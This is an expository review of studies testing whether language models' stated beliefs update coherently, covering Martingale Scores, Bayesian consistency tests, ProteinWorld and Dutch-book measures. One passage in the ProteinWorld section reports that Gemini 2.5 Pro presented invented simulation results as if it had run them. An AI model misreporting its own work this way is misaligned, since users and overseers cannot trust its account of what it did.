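The chain rule makes a language model's token probabilities coherent, but it does not ensure that the model's stated beliefs are coherent. A researcher can test stated beliefs by recording one, letting the model reason or read new evidence, and recording the belief again. A coherent agent should not expect its belief to move in a known direction. But a single belief may rise for good reason, so the test has to look for a pattern across many questions.

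### Regressing the change on the starting belief

*Martingale Score* proposes fitting a straight line to such data:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, M is zero apart from sampling error. The researchers interpret a positive slope as belief entrenchment, a tendency to move further in the direction one already leans.

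The direction and predictability of belief changes depend on the constant as well as the slope. With a slope of 0.1 and a constant of 0.05, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.13 and a belief of 0.2 rises by 0.07, so a model that doubts a claim comes to doubt it less. A model that raised every belief by 0.1 would have a slope of zero, but its changes would still be predictable.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models. The questions were forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against them), and whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It was given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to argue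 only for its existing belief. A judge model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the text and assigned a probability after each step.

| Questions | Mean score, chain of thought | Positive scores, chain of thought | Statistically significant scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

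Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive, 48 of them significantly so. Each score describes a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up. If a slope of 0.103 applied at each of ten steps, a belief would end up about 2.7 times as far from the point where the expected change is zero. The prompt to think critically hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no special instructions.

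Most scores for debates on forecasting were close to zero, and 12 of the 18 were slightly negative. They were also imprecise, since even a score of −0.093 was not statistically significant. Debates about papers produced some of the largest positive scores, up to 0.25.

The three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for one's existing belief. That prompt should produce the most entrenchment. The models may have argued for the same verdict on nearly every paper. The beliefs that started furthest from that verdict would then have moved the most, making the slope negative. The published mean of 0.086 for paper review seems to ignore the signs of the scores. Including them gives a mean of 0.057.

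### A coherent forecaster with a slope of 2

Suppose a forecaster is coherent but underconfident. She gives a probability of 0.6 to events that occur 80 per cent of the time, and 0.4 to events that occur 20 per cent of the time. When she learns each outcome, she changes her probability to 1 or 0. Her beliefs of 0.6 rise by 0.2 on average, and her beliefs of 0.4 fall by 0.2. The two starting beliefs differ by 0.2 and the average changes differ by 0.4, so the slope of the change against the starting belief is 2.

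This is about twenty times the mean score on ChangeMyView, yet she conditionalizes perfectly. The regression weights her later beliefs by how often events happen, not by her own probabilities, so the result reflects her poor calibration. If an overconfident forecaster says 0.8 for events that occur 60 per cent of the time and 0.2 for events that occur 40 per cent of the time, her slope would be −0.67, though she too might be updating perfectly.

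The models in the experiment learned no outcomes and read only their own reasoning. Conditionalization strictly requires no change in belief in this case, because an ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion her evidence supports. But a real reasoner can draw new conclusions from the same evidence by thinking longer. She might give a cautious first impression and then find that careful thought usually supports it more strongly. Her slope would be positive even though her forecasts improved as she thought.

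Accuracy therefore helps to distinguish caution from entrenchment. In forecasting, combinations of model and prompt with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. This counts against the charitable reading, but the correlation is across combinations of model and prompt, and a prompt that demands one-sided arguments could worsen both measures. The researchers did not find the link in paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. They also report that beliefs moved slightly towards the truth on average, so reasoning helped somewhat despite the positive slopes.

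A low sampling temperature might also have created a positive slope, even in a coherent model, by favouring the likelier tokens. The researchers ran most models at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 picks the likelier one about 98 per cent of the time, so a model that slightly favoured "yes" would nearly always write the arguments for "yes". But Gemini 2.0 Flash ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its chain-of-thought scores were no lower than average (0.039 in forecasting and 0.115 on ChangeMyView). Temperature is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

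### Whose belief the judge reports

The judge is instructed to give the probability that the answer is "yes", according to its own assessment as an independent observer. If it followed this literally, it would report how far the reasoning had persuaded it rather than how confident the reasoning model seemed, so the score would partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to arguments.

GPT-4o's numbers had a correlation of 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's on 3,834 problems, and of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each read about twenty problems. The numbers are therefore not peculiar to GPT-4o. But the people received the same request as the judge models, so their agreement does not establish that the numbers are the reasoning model's beliefs.

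The judge also receives all the steps of a transcript at once. It is supposed to base each number on the text up to that point, but it can see where the reasoning ends up. If some of a coming change leaks into the earlier number, even a coherent reasoner gets a positive score. Suppose that starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, that changes at each step have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a fifth of each change leaks backwards. The slope would be approximately

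0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1² / 0.2² = 0.04,

which is about the mean score for forecasting. Leakage would affect debates too, and debate scores on forecasting were slightly negative on average, so leakage is probably not the whole explanation. However, beliefs moved less in debates, which left less to leak.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

A companion test comes from economics. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a belief p in a yes-or-no proposition, they define

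movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all changes,

uncertainty = p × (1 − p).

The expected movement in a Bayesian's beliefs equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. For example, someone might watch two fair coins land one after the other and track her belief that both will be heads.

| Coins | Beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 |
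| heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 |
| tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75), none of which remains at the end. A person who swings back and forth between beliefs without becoming more certain has too much movement, and one who becomes certain through small steps in the same direction may have too little.

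The test is closely related to the Martingale Score. For a single change, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals

(2 × old p − 1) × (old p − new p).

Excess movement is positive when a belief moves towards 0.5 and negative when it moves away. If beliefs do not rise or fall on average, average excess movement equals −2 times the slope times the variance of the starting beliefs, so it has the opposite sign to the slope. A change that starts from exactly 0.5 adds nothing to excess movement. The movement test also has the same problem with the underconfident forecaster. When she learns the outcomes, her average movement is 0.20 and her uncertainty falls by 0.24, so she appears to move too little.

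Augenblick and Rabin also work out how several common biases affect the test. Their example shows why a positive slope need not mean attachment to a prior belief. Someone has a well-calibrated credence of 0.2 in H and receives a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, so the report is against H with probability 0.68 and for it with probability 0.32. The table gives the resulting beliefs for four people, with the slope each would have if half her starting beliefs were 0.2 and half were 0.8.

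| How she updates | Report against H | Report for H | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Gives the report half its proper weight | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.182 | 0.06 |
| Counts her prior twice | 0.015 | 0.200 | 0.074 | 0.42 |
| Counts the report twice | 0.015 | 0.800 | 0.266 | −0.22 |

Counting the prior twice resembles confirmation bias, but someone who is merely too cautious about new evidence also has a positive slope. Her slope of 0.06 is within the range of language models' scores. A positive Martingale Score therefore doesn't show whether a model counts its prior twice or is just too cautious about new evidence.

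People can err in the other direction. Augenblick and Rabin found 20 per cent more movement than uncertainty reduction in 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 geopolitical events. They calculated that reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess.

### Beliefs about experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to newer models that received real data. The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best combination of components, such as a ligand, a base and a solvent for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments and then received the measured results. A judge, GPT-5-mini, used the model's reasoning to estimate the probability that the model assigned to each option being in the best combination.

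The pattern was the opposite of the one in *Martingale Score*. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as later. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data rather than sticking to their earlier beliefs.

Noise in the recorded beliefs could produce the same pattern. A starting belief that the judge happens to record too high will usually be followed by a lower number, even if the true belief has not changed. For a coherent agent, Akke and colleagues show that the measured slope approaches

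−(noise variance) / (variance of true beliefs + noise variance).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.04, the slope is −0.038. The mean forecasting score in *Martingale Score* is equally large but positive. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the positive scores there, and may have made them too small.

To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues use the belief recorded one step before the starting belief:

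corrected slope = Cov(change, earlier belief) / Cov(starting belief, earlier belief),

where Cov is the covariance. The noise in the earlier belief affects neither the starting belief nor the change, provided that errors at different steps are independent. They tested this on a simulated Bayesian with noisy reports. The uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002. A similar correction reduced its excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. The models still appeared to overreact after both corrections. The correction to the slope needs an earlier belief, however, so it cannot be applied to the first revision, where the models' beliefs moved the most.

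Overconfident starting beliefs are another possible cause, as with the forecaster whose slope was −0.67. A model might remember from the chemical literature that a certain ligand usually works well, trust it too much, and then revise sensibly when the results are poor. Akke and colleagues varied the models' prior knowledge by replacing the chemical names with generic labels in one version of the task and disguising the whole problem with unrelated words, such as names of birds and cars, in another. The models appeared to overreact to a similar degree in all versions, so overconfidence about chemistry is not the main cause. But a model that knows nothing about the options still has to choose a first batch, and the judge may mistake an arbitrary choice for a belief.

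Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. These beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the judge's estimates and gave the same result. The two measures are not fully independent, because the judge saw the chosen experiments as well as the reasoning. However, the judge often gave substantial probability to options the model had not chosen. A model's choice can also change without its beliefs changing, if it tries a new option just to learn about it.

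The models in *Martingale Score* had only their own reasoning to go on, whereas here they received measurements. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench their beliefs when they get no data and overreact when they get some. The strength of the evidence may matter too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If models do the same, a single score cannot describe a model's updating in general.

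### Forecasts revised on news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared how models and people revise their forecasts. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a related news headline. A model first gave its confidence on a ten-point scale as of the day the question opened, then again as of the headline's date, with the headline in the prompt. They compared this change with how the Metaculus community forecast moved over the same period. They tested three small models trained to reason, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a matching version of each without that training.

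The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the community's, or stayed still when it did, for only 22 to 35 per cent of the pairs. The versions trained to reason did better. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the two larger reasoning models matched the community 47 and 49 per cent of the time. They seem to judge the direction of a change better than they express it in numbers. Part of this gap may come from the ten-point scale, which is too coarse to show small revisions, while even the smallest movement in the community forecast was counted as a change.

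Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to news. But each model saw only one headline, while the community forecast reflects everything that happened between the two dates, so even an ideal forecaster who saw only that headline might have moved less than the community did. To address this, they also gave the models the whole sequence of headlines. Agreement on direction fell from 35 to 32 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34 to 30 per cent for the 8-billion one. Adding the community's own forecast to the prompt did not measurably help either, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem.

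This comparison can catch a failure that the other two tests miss, since a model that ignored every headline would pass both.

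## Whether stated beliefs follow Bayes' rule when evidence arrives

To tell whether a belief has moved by the right amount, a researcher needs to know how strong the evidence was. The Martingale Score does without this knowledge. Other tests start from a prior probability for a hypothesis H and from two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the evidence E if H is true and if H is false. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior,

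P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)],

which the researcher compares with the posterior that the model gives. If the prior is 0.3 and the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, the correct posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. A model that answers 0.45 has moved in the right direction, but less than half as far as it should.

In some experiments the researcher invents the task and puts all the probabilities in the prompt, so any posterior that differs from the one Bayes' rule gives is an error. For questions about the real world, nobody may know the right likelihoods, so researchers ask the model for its own. This tests only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A model can pass with absurd likelihoods, or fail with a sensible posterior because it misjudged a likelihood.

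The prior and the posterior often come from separate prompts, so the model does not revise a belief between them. But with fixed weights, its answer to a prompt containing E amounts to a plan for what to believe after learning E. If the answers are credences, then by the betting argument for conditionalization, this plan must match the model's prior credence in H given E.

### The same two sentences in either order

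Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. In one of their ten categories, the hypotheses are novelists. The prior is the token probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The posterior is the same probability when the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" comes first. The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" when the sentence about Austen comes first. For each pair of authors they calculated

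expected update = log [P(E | author 1) / P(E | author 2)],

observed update = log (posterior odds) − log (prior odds),

where the odds are the first author's probability divided by the second's. For a perfect Bayesian the two updates are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, here across 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation.

The coefficient was positive for every model and rose from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. Because the coefficient is itself a correlation, it doesn't measure whether updates are the right size, and a model whose updates were all a third as large as they should be would still score 1. Lukas Fluri and colleagues had earlier measured errors instead and found no improvement in Bayesian consistency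 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Every model updated too little. The slope of observed updates against expected ones would be 1 for a Bayesian, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models that Imran and colleagues list. Suppose a model starts with odds of 2 to 1 for Shakespeare over Austen and assigns the evidence eight times as much probability under Austen. The odds should become 4 to 1 for Austen, a probability of 0.8. With a slope of one third, the evidence shifts the odds by only a factor of 2, which makes them even.

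Noise may explain much of this shortfall. The expected updates are calculated from the probabilities of whole phrases, which depend on wording as well as meaning, and noise in the expected updates lowers the fitted slope. If all the disagreement came from such noise, a model that responded fully to the evidence would have a slope equal to the square of its correlation coefficient. For the largest Qwen model, that slope would be 0.55, not far above the measured 0.48. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open, though they found smaller slopes where the evidence was less probable.

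A base model can fail this test even though its token probabilities obey the chain rule. The prior and likelihood come from a text that names the author first, while the posterior comes from one that names the author last, and the chain rule doesn't require probabilities from different texts to agree. The coefficient measures how close a model comes to treating the two orders as descriptions of the same person, and larger models come closer.

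### When the model supplies the likelihoods

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave seven instruction-tuned models part of a patient's record and asked whether the patient would be classified as diabetic. They then revealed the rest of the record in the same conversation and asked again. The prior and posterior were the token probabilities of "T" as opposed to "F" before and after the reveal. The mean squared difference between the model's posterior and the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own probabilities was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, or typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points. All the models except GPT-4o also predicted the diagnosis worse with the full record than with part of it.

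The format of the answers may exaggerate the incoherence. A model that puts the chance of diabetes at 60 per cent may give "T" a token probability near 1, like the model in Wagner and Abend's coin example. That probability is far from any sensible posterior and incurs a large penalty when the answer is wrong. Pal and colleagues also asked for stated probabilities, but the models often refused to give them.

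A small gap between a model's stated posterior and the Bayesian one can also mislead, because two errors can cancel. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with and without a user's opinion in the prompt, applying Bayes' rule to the model's own stated probabilities. A user who agrees with the evidence tends to push a model that updates too much further from the Bayesian answer, but can bring one that updates too little closer to it, even though the model has only deferred to the user. Atwell and colleagues describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason.

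Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, call a model's departure from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. They compared several ways of having a model combine evidence with its beliefs. Some produced nearly Bayesian posteriors, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic posteriors often led to better task results than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world badly.

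Suppose a model states that a symptom has a probability of 0.9 with a disease and 0.1 without it, when the correct figures are 0.6 and 0.4. If the prior is 0.5 and the symptom is observed, the model's stated figures imply a posterior of 0.9, but the correct posterior is 0.6. A model that updates only to 0.65 is inconsistent with its own stated figures but close to the correct answer.

In the diabetes experiment, by contrast, the calculated posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own posterior for every model except GPT-4o. The one-character answers could explain this, because they would make the models' own posteriors too extreme. In either experiment, a gap between the two posteriors shows that some of the numbers must be wrong, but not which ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks reported beliefs against the law of total expectation, and that check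 has the same limit.

### Twenty questions and invented proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used one task of each kind. In its version of twenty questions, a model tries to identify a hidden animal. The model keeps a list of candidates and, after each answer, gives the probability that each candidate fits all the clues so far. These probabilities, scaled to sum to 1, are its posterior. For the reference, the model takes the answerer's role and answers each question separately for each animal, and the researchers multiply the probabilities of the answers that were actually given.

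For example, suppose the clues are that the animal spends most of its life in water and lives somewhere cold. If the model gives these clues probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 for an otter and 0.6 and 0.9 for a penguin, the products are 0.24 and 0.54. With equal priors, the penguin should have a posterior of 0.69. A model that then rates the two animals as equally good fits is inconsistent with the probabilities it gave.

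The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent once the animal is fixed, but answers to similar questions may not be. A model that is unsure whether a hippopotamus counts as a water animal might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 for both "Does it live in water?" and "Is it aquatic?". The reference gives two yeses a probability of 0.25, but the two answers will almost always agree, so a probability close to 0.5 is more sensible. A coherent model could therefore differ more and more from the reference as similar questions accumulate.

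The other task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that the researchers can calculate. Each world contains eight invented proteins with randomly chosen properties. The prompt gives the prior and describes how eight hidden attributes vary within each protein and how six experiments measure them. The model chooses an experiment, receives the result and outputs a probability for each protein. In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute, whose values follow a bell curve for each protein.

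Filbry and colleagues work through a smaller example with four equally likely proteins, in which the first measurement is −1.466. Each protein's likelihood is the height of its bell curve at that value.

| Protein | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Correct posterior | Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.430 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 |
| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.808 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 |
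| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.209 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, Gemma ranked the proteins correctly but gave Nebulase more than ten times its correct probability. When it could reason before answering, it wrote out each of the four likelihoods and gave the correct posterior to three decimal places.

The full experiments showed the same contrast. Without reasoning, all five open models were far from the reference after a few experiments on both tasks. They gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three newer models were almost exact on the simple protein task, however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors were arithmetic slips or answers cut off when the model ran out of tokens, often after it had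 found the right answer early and spent thousands more tokens checking it.

Reasoning helped less in the game of twenty questions, where the best model stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions. In this game the model has to supply its own likelihoods and evaluate many animals against a growing list of clues, whereas the protein task only requires arithmetic on numbers in the prompt.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another through non-linear formulas and the experiments are noisy. No formula gives the likelihood of a result, because it is an average over all the attribute values a protein might have. Researchers usually estimate it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random sets of attributes for each protein and averages the probability of the result. The table gives the posteriors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, after two experiments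 in a world of four equally likely proteins.

| How the posterior was found | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' reference | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini, reasoning only | 10% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Gemini, told not to simulate | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini, reasoning and code | 37% | 21% | 15% | 27% |

With reasoning only, Gemini recognized that the problem needed a simulation, but it could not run one and reported invented results as if it had. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42 per cent chance of being right. Such an error is hard to undo, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.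 The small remaining differences from the reference are about what random sampling would produce, since the reference is also a simulation.

Not all reasoning models invent simulation results. Gemma 4 31B identified that it could not run code and went straight to a rough approximation.

### Bets on answers given at one time

Bayes' rule needs a single prior to start from. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50 per cent chance of winning the next presidential election and anyone else 55 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so no posterior can be the right one for it. A bookie could sell it a bet on each outcome for a total of 1.05 and pay out only 1, whoever won.

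Filbry and colleagues looked for such Dutch books in forecasts by three models. They used ten scenarios for each of three requirements:

- the probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1;
- a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one;
- two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

When models answered each question in a separate conversation, over half the scenarios were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and requirement. When they answered related questions within one dialogue, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them, for example by subtracting the 50 per cent it has just given a Democrat from 100.

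The high violation rate across conversations includes minor violations. A violation of one percentage point counts as much as one of fifty, and a series of six nested events fails if any two are out of order. Some of the paired descriptions also differ in meaning. In one pair, the first description is about whether courts will "block" a rule on postal voting and the second is about whether they will "strike down" the rule, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

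Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, also measured the size of the incoherence. They gave fifteen models a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. They used a separate conversation for each of the 14 events made up of one or more of these ranges that were neither impossible nor certain. They then searched by computer for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit for a total stake of 1.

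In one case, the model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and "either a small fall or a small rise" 0.8167. The first two sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bookie could buy bets on the fall and the rise and sell a bet on "either", with each bet paying a third of a unit, and make 0.0111 whatever happens. To make the forecasts coherent, at least one of them would have to change by at least 0.0111.

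Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, then, making Mistral's fourteen forecasts coherent would require changing at least one of them by 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Zero profit would mean that some probability distribution fits all the answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that no further test of the same answers could then show them to be incoherent. Coherent answers can still be bad forecasts, as when a forecaster is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow.

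Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero, much as sharing a dialogue did for Gemini and Gemma. In five repetitions, 95 per cent of the answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. The model became less coherent when told to count past returns in each range before forecasting, but more coherent when given the counts.

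Even irrelevant notes could do harm, such as one saying that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. One of the most harmful notes mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. The same note accompanied every question, so a model that moved its estimates toward 70 per cent would raise its probability for an unlikely event without lowering that of the event's negation by the same amount.

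These results complicate the tests that use a model's own numbers. If researchers collect the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in separate conversations, the numbers may clash for the same reason that the election forecasts do, before any question of updating arises. They might clash less if the model gave them all in one dialogue, but then it could also work out the posterior from the numbers already on the page. (Whether separate conversations belong to a single agent at all is a further question.)

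### What an exact posterior shows

The protein prompts supply the prior and the means of calculating every likelihood, so an exact answer shows that a model knows Bayes' rule and can apply it. The model could do this without having any credence of its own, just as a student can answer an exam question about an imaginary coin without any credence about how it will land.

Gemma could apply Bayes' rule in writing, but its immediate answers did not follow it. On the same evidence, it gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning. A bookie who could decide when the model reasons would buy a bet on Xylocorein from it at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one, for a sure profit of 0.324. The small transformers trained on artificial data could not state the rule, but their token probabilities match the Bayesian posterior closely without any written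 steps.

Written reasoning still counts as updating if the model consistently relies on the result. In ProteinWorld the models also chose which experiments to run, and with reasoning Gemma eventually assigned the right protein as much probability as the Bayesian program did. If Gemma had chosen its experiments badly, it would have assigned that protein less probability than the program did. This is some evidence that Gemma used its posteriors to choose them, although choosing a useful experiment may not require an accurate posterior.

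A film-rating task in *BayesBench* measures how well models infer a viewer's type separately from how well they use that inference to predict ratings. Samanta and colleagues described four types of film viewer and showed each model 50 ratings by an unknown user, with the films' titles and genres disguised. They asked for the probability that the user was of each type, and the probability of each possible rating for one more film. The second answer should be the average of the four types' rating probabilities, weighted by the type probabilities in the first answer. The table shows how far each answer was from the Bayesian one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

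| Model | Type of viewer | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type but worse at giving probabilities for the rating. Part of the error was unavoidable, since the prompt gave only each type's average rating for a film, while the reference used the full distribution. The larger models may also have put most of their probability on the likeliest rating, as a model trained to choose the best answer would. Naming the likeliest type in the prompt modestly improved some models' predictions. The models answered without reasoning, so a model that worked through the average in writing might still get it right.

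Putting a more accurate belief in the prompt does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play games that required inferring hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. Linear probes of the models' internal activity usually recovered these facts more accurately than the models stated them, though in long games the internal estimates drifted away from Bayesian updating. Acting optimally on the recovered estimates would have raised the payoff in about 95 per cent of games, but adding them to the prompt did not consistently improve the models' play.

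## Incoherent credences, or no credences at all?

In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, a model's internal activity, its stated belief and its next move could each suggest a different estimate of the same hidden fact. Such a model might have incoherent beliefs, or it might have no settled belief at all. The same two explanations are possible whenever a model fails a coherence test.

Suppose that a model in the drug trial gives patient 51 a 60 per cent chance of recovery, and that its predictions average 66 per cent after it invents more patients. To conclude that the model has incoherent credences, one needs three premises:

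- the figures are the model's credences;
- both figures concern the same proposition, that patient 51 recovers;
- when the model gave the earlier figure, it already had a plan that leads to the later ones.

Someone who thinks the figures are probabilities for text, whose order can matter, rejects the premise about the proposition, while someone who thinks models have no credences rejects the premise that the figures are credences. On a milder view, the figures are credences to some degree and coherent to some degree. The premise about a plan raises a separate problem, because it is unclear who would hold such a plan from one prompt to the next.

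The table sets out what each reading of the drift predicts.

| Reading | If the prompt makes clear what kind of list it is | Direct questions about patient 51 | Decisions about patient 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent credences | drift remains | answers drift too | follow the drifting figure |
| Coherent probabilities for text | drift shrinks | answers can stay steady | need not follow the list |
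| No credences | no clear prediction | answers depend on wording | follow no figure reliably |
| Credences to a degree | varies by model | steadier in some models | follow the figure more closely in some models |

The list experiments do not show which of these readings is correct, because the models may have ignored Falck and colleagues' statement that the data were independent, and Kim and colleagues did not ask the models direct questions. The evidence on models' decisions is more useful for choosing between the readings.

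### Probabilities for text

A forecaster makes no mistake if its forecast drifts because the order of a list matters. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that the wording of a question can have a similar effect. Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of the training text. One always asserts a claim and writes formally 60 per cent of the time. The other always denies it and writes formally 40 per cent of the time. After a formal question, the text has a 0.6 probability of coming from the author who asserts the claim, so a model with the lowest possible log loss gives assent a probability of 0.6. After an informal question, it gives 0.4. A trader can buy a bet on the claim from the model at 0.40, sell the same bet back at 0.60, and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true.

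Both figures are correct as forecasts of text, and more data would only confirm them. Log loss scores each prediction against the words that came next and does not compare two answers to the same question. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who wrote a text. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about whether the claim is true, so the two figures cannot both be the right credence in it. A model could predict text perfectly and still be open to a sure loss when people treat its predictions as opinions.

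This predicts more incoherence between differently worded prompts than within one format. Dragonevskiy's measurements on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters partly support this. Credences within one question format were close to coherent, while bets across formats could make a sure profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. But bets on a claim and its negation could be just as profitable, and the two-author example does not explain that. Dragonevskiy attributes such failures to limits on what networks can represent.

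If log loss causes the clash between formats, training that compares answers across prompts should reduce it, much as Kim and colleagues' penalty reduces drift within a list. Dragonevskiy trained models against a program that looks for profitable bets. This reduced the losses on negations about a hundredfold, and an ablation showed that the improvement across formats also came from the program. But misleading patterns in human text cannot explain every failure, since the bandit transformers of Chen, Du and colleagues drifted without being trained on any.

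### Whether the figures measure a credence

Keeling and Street defend claims about what researchers mean by a model's confidence, whether models have credences, and whether anyone can measure them. They argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence mean it literally. The term can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in propositions about films and many other subjects, as well as about which word comes next. Researchers also want more than well-calibrated numbers. Many say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Those who give this warning assume that the model has some confidence of its own to report.

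Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps to produce behaviour, so whether a language model has credences depends on what causes its behaviour. The best evidence for credences would be an ability that they explain better than anything else does. Models can move around a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout, but they may do this by having degrees of confidence about the layout or by relying on patterns in how people write about space. Probes can predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, but they could also do so by detecting a desire that happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

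Since Keeling and Street wrote in July 2024, Tsvilodub and colleagues have come closer to what the argument needs. Inside a fine-tuned Gemma model, they found beliefs that have degrees and affect the model's recommendations. But this finding concerns one narrow task, and the effect hardly appeared in Qwen.

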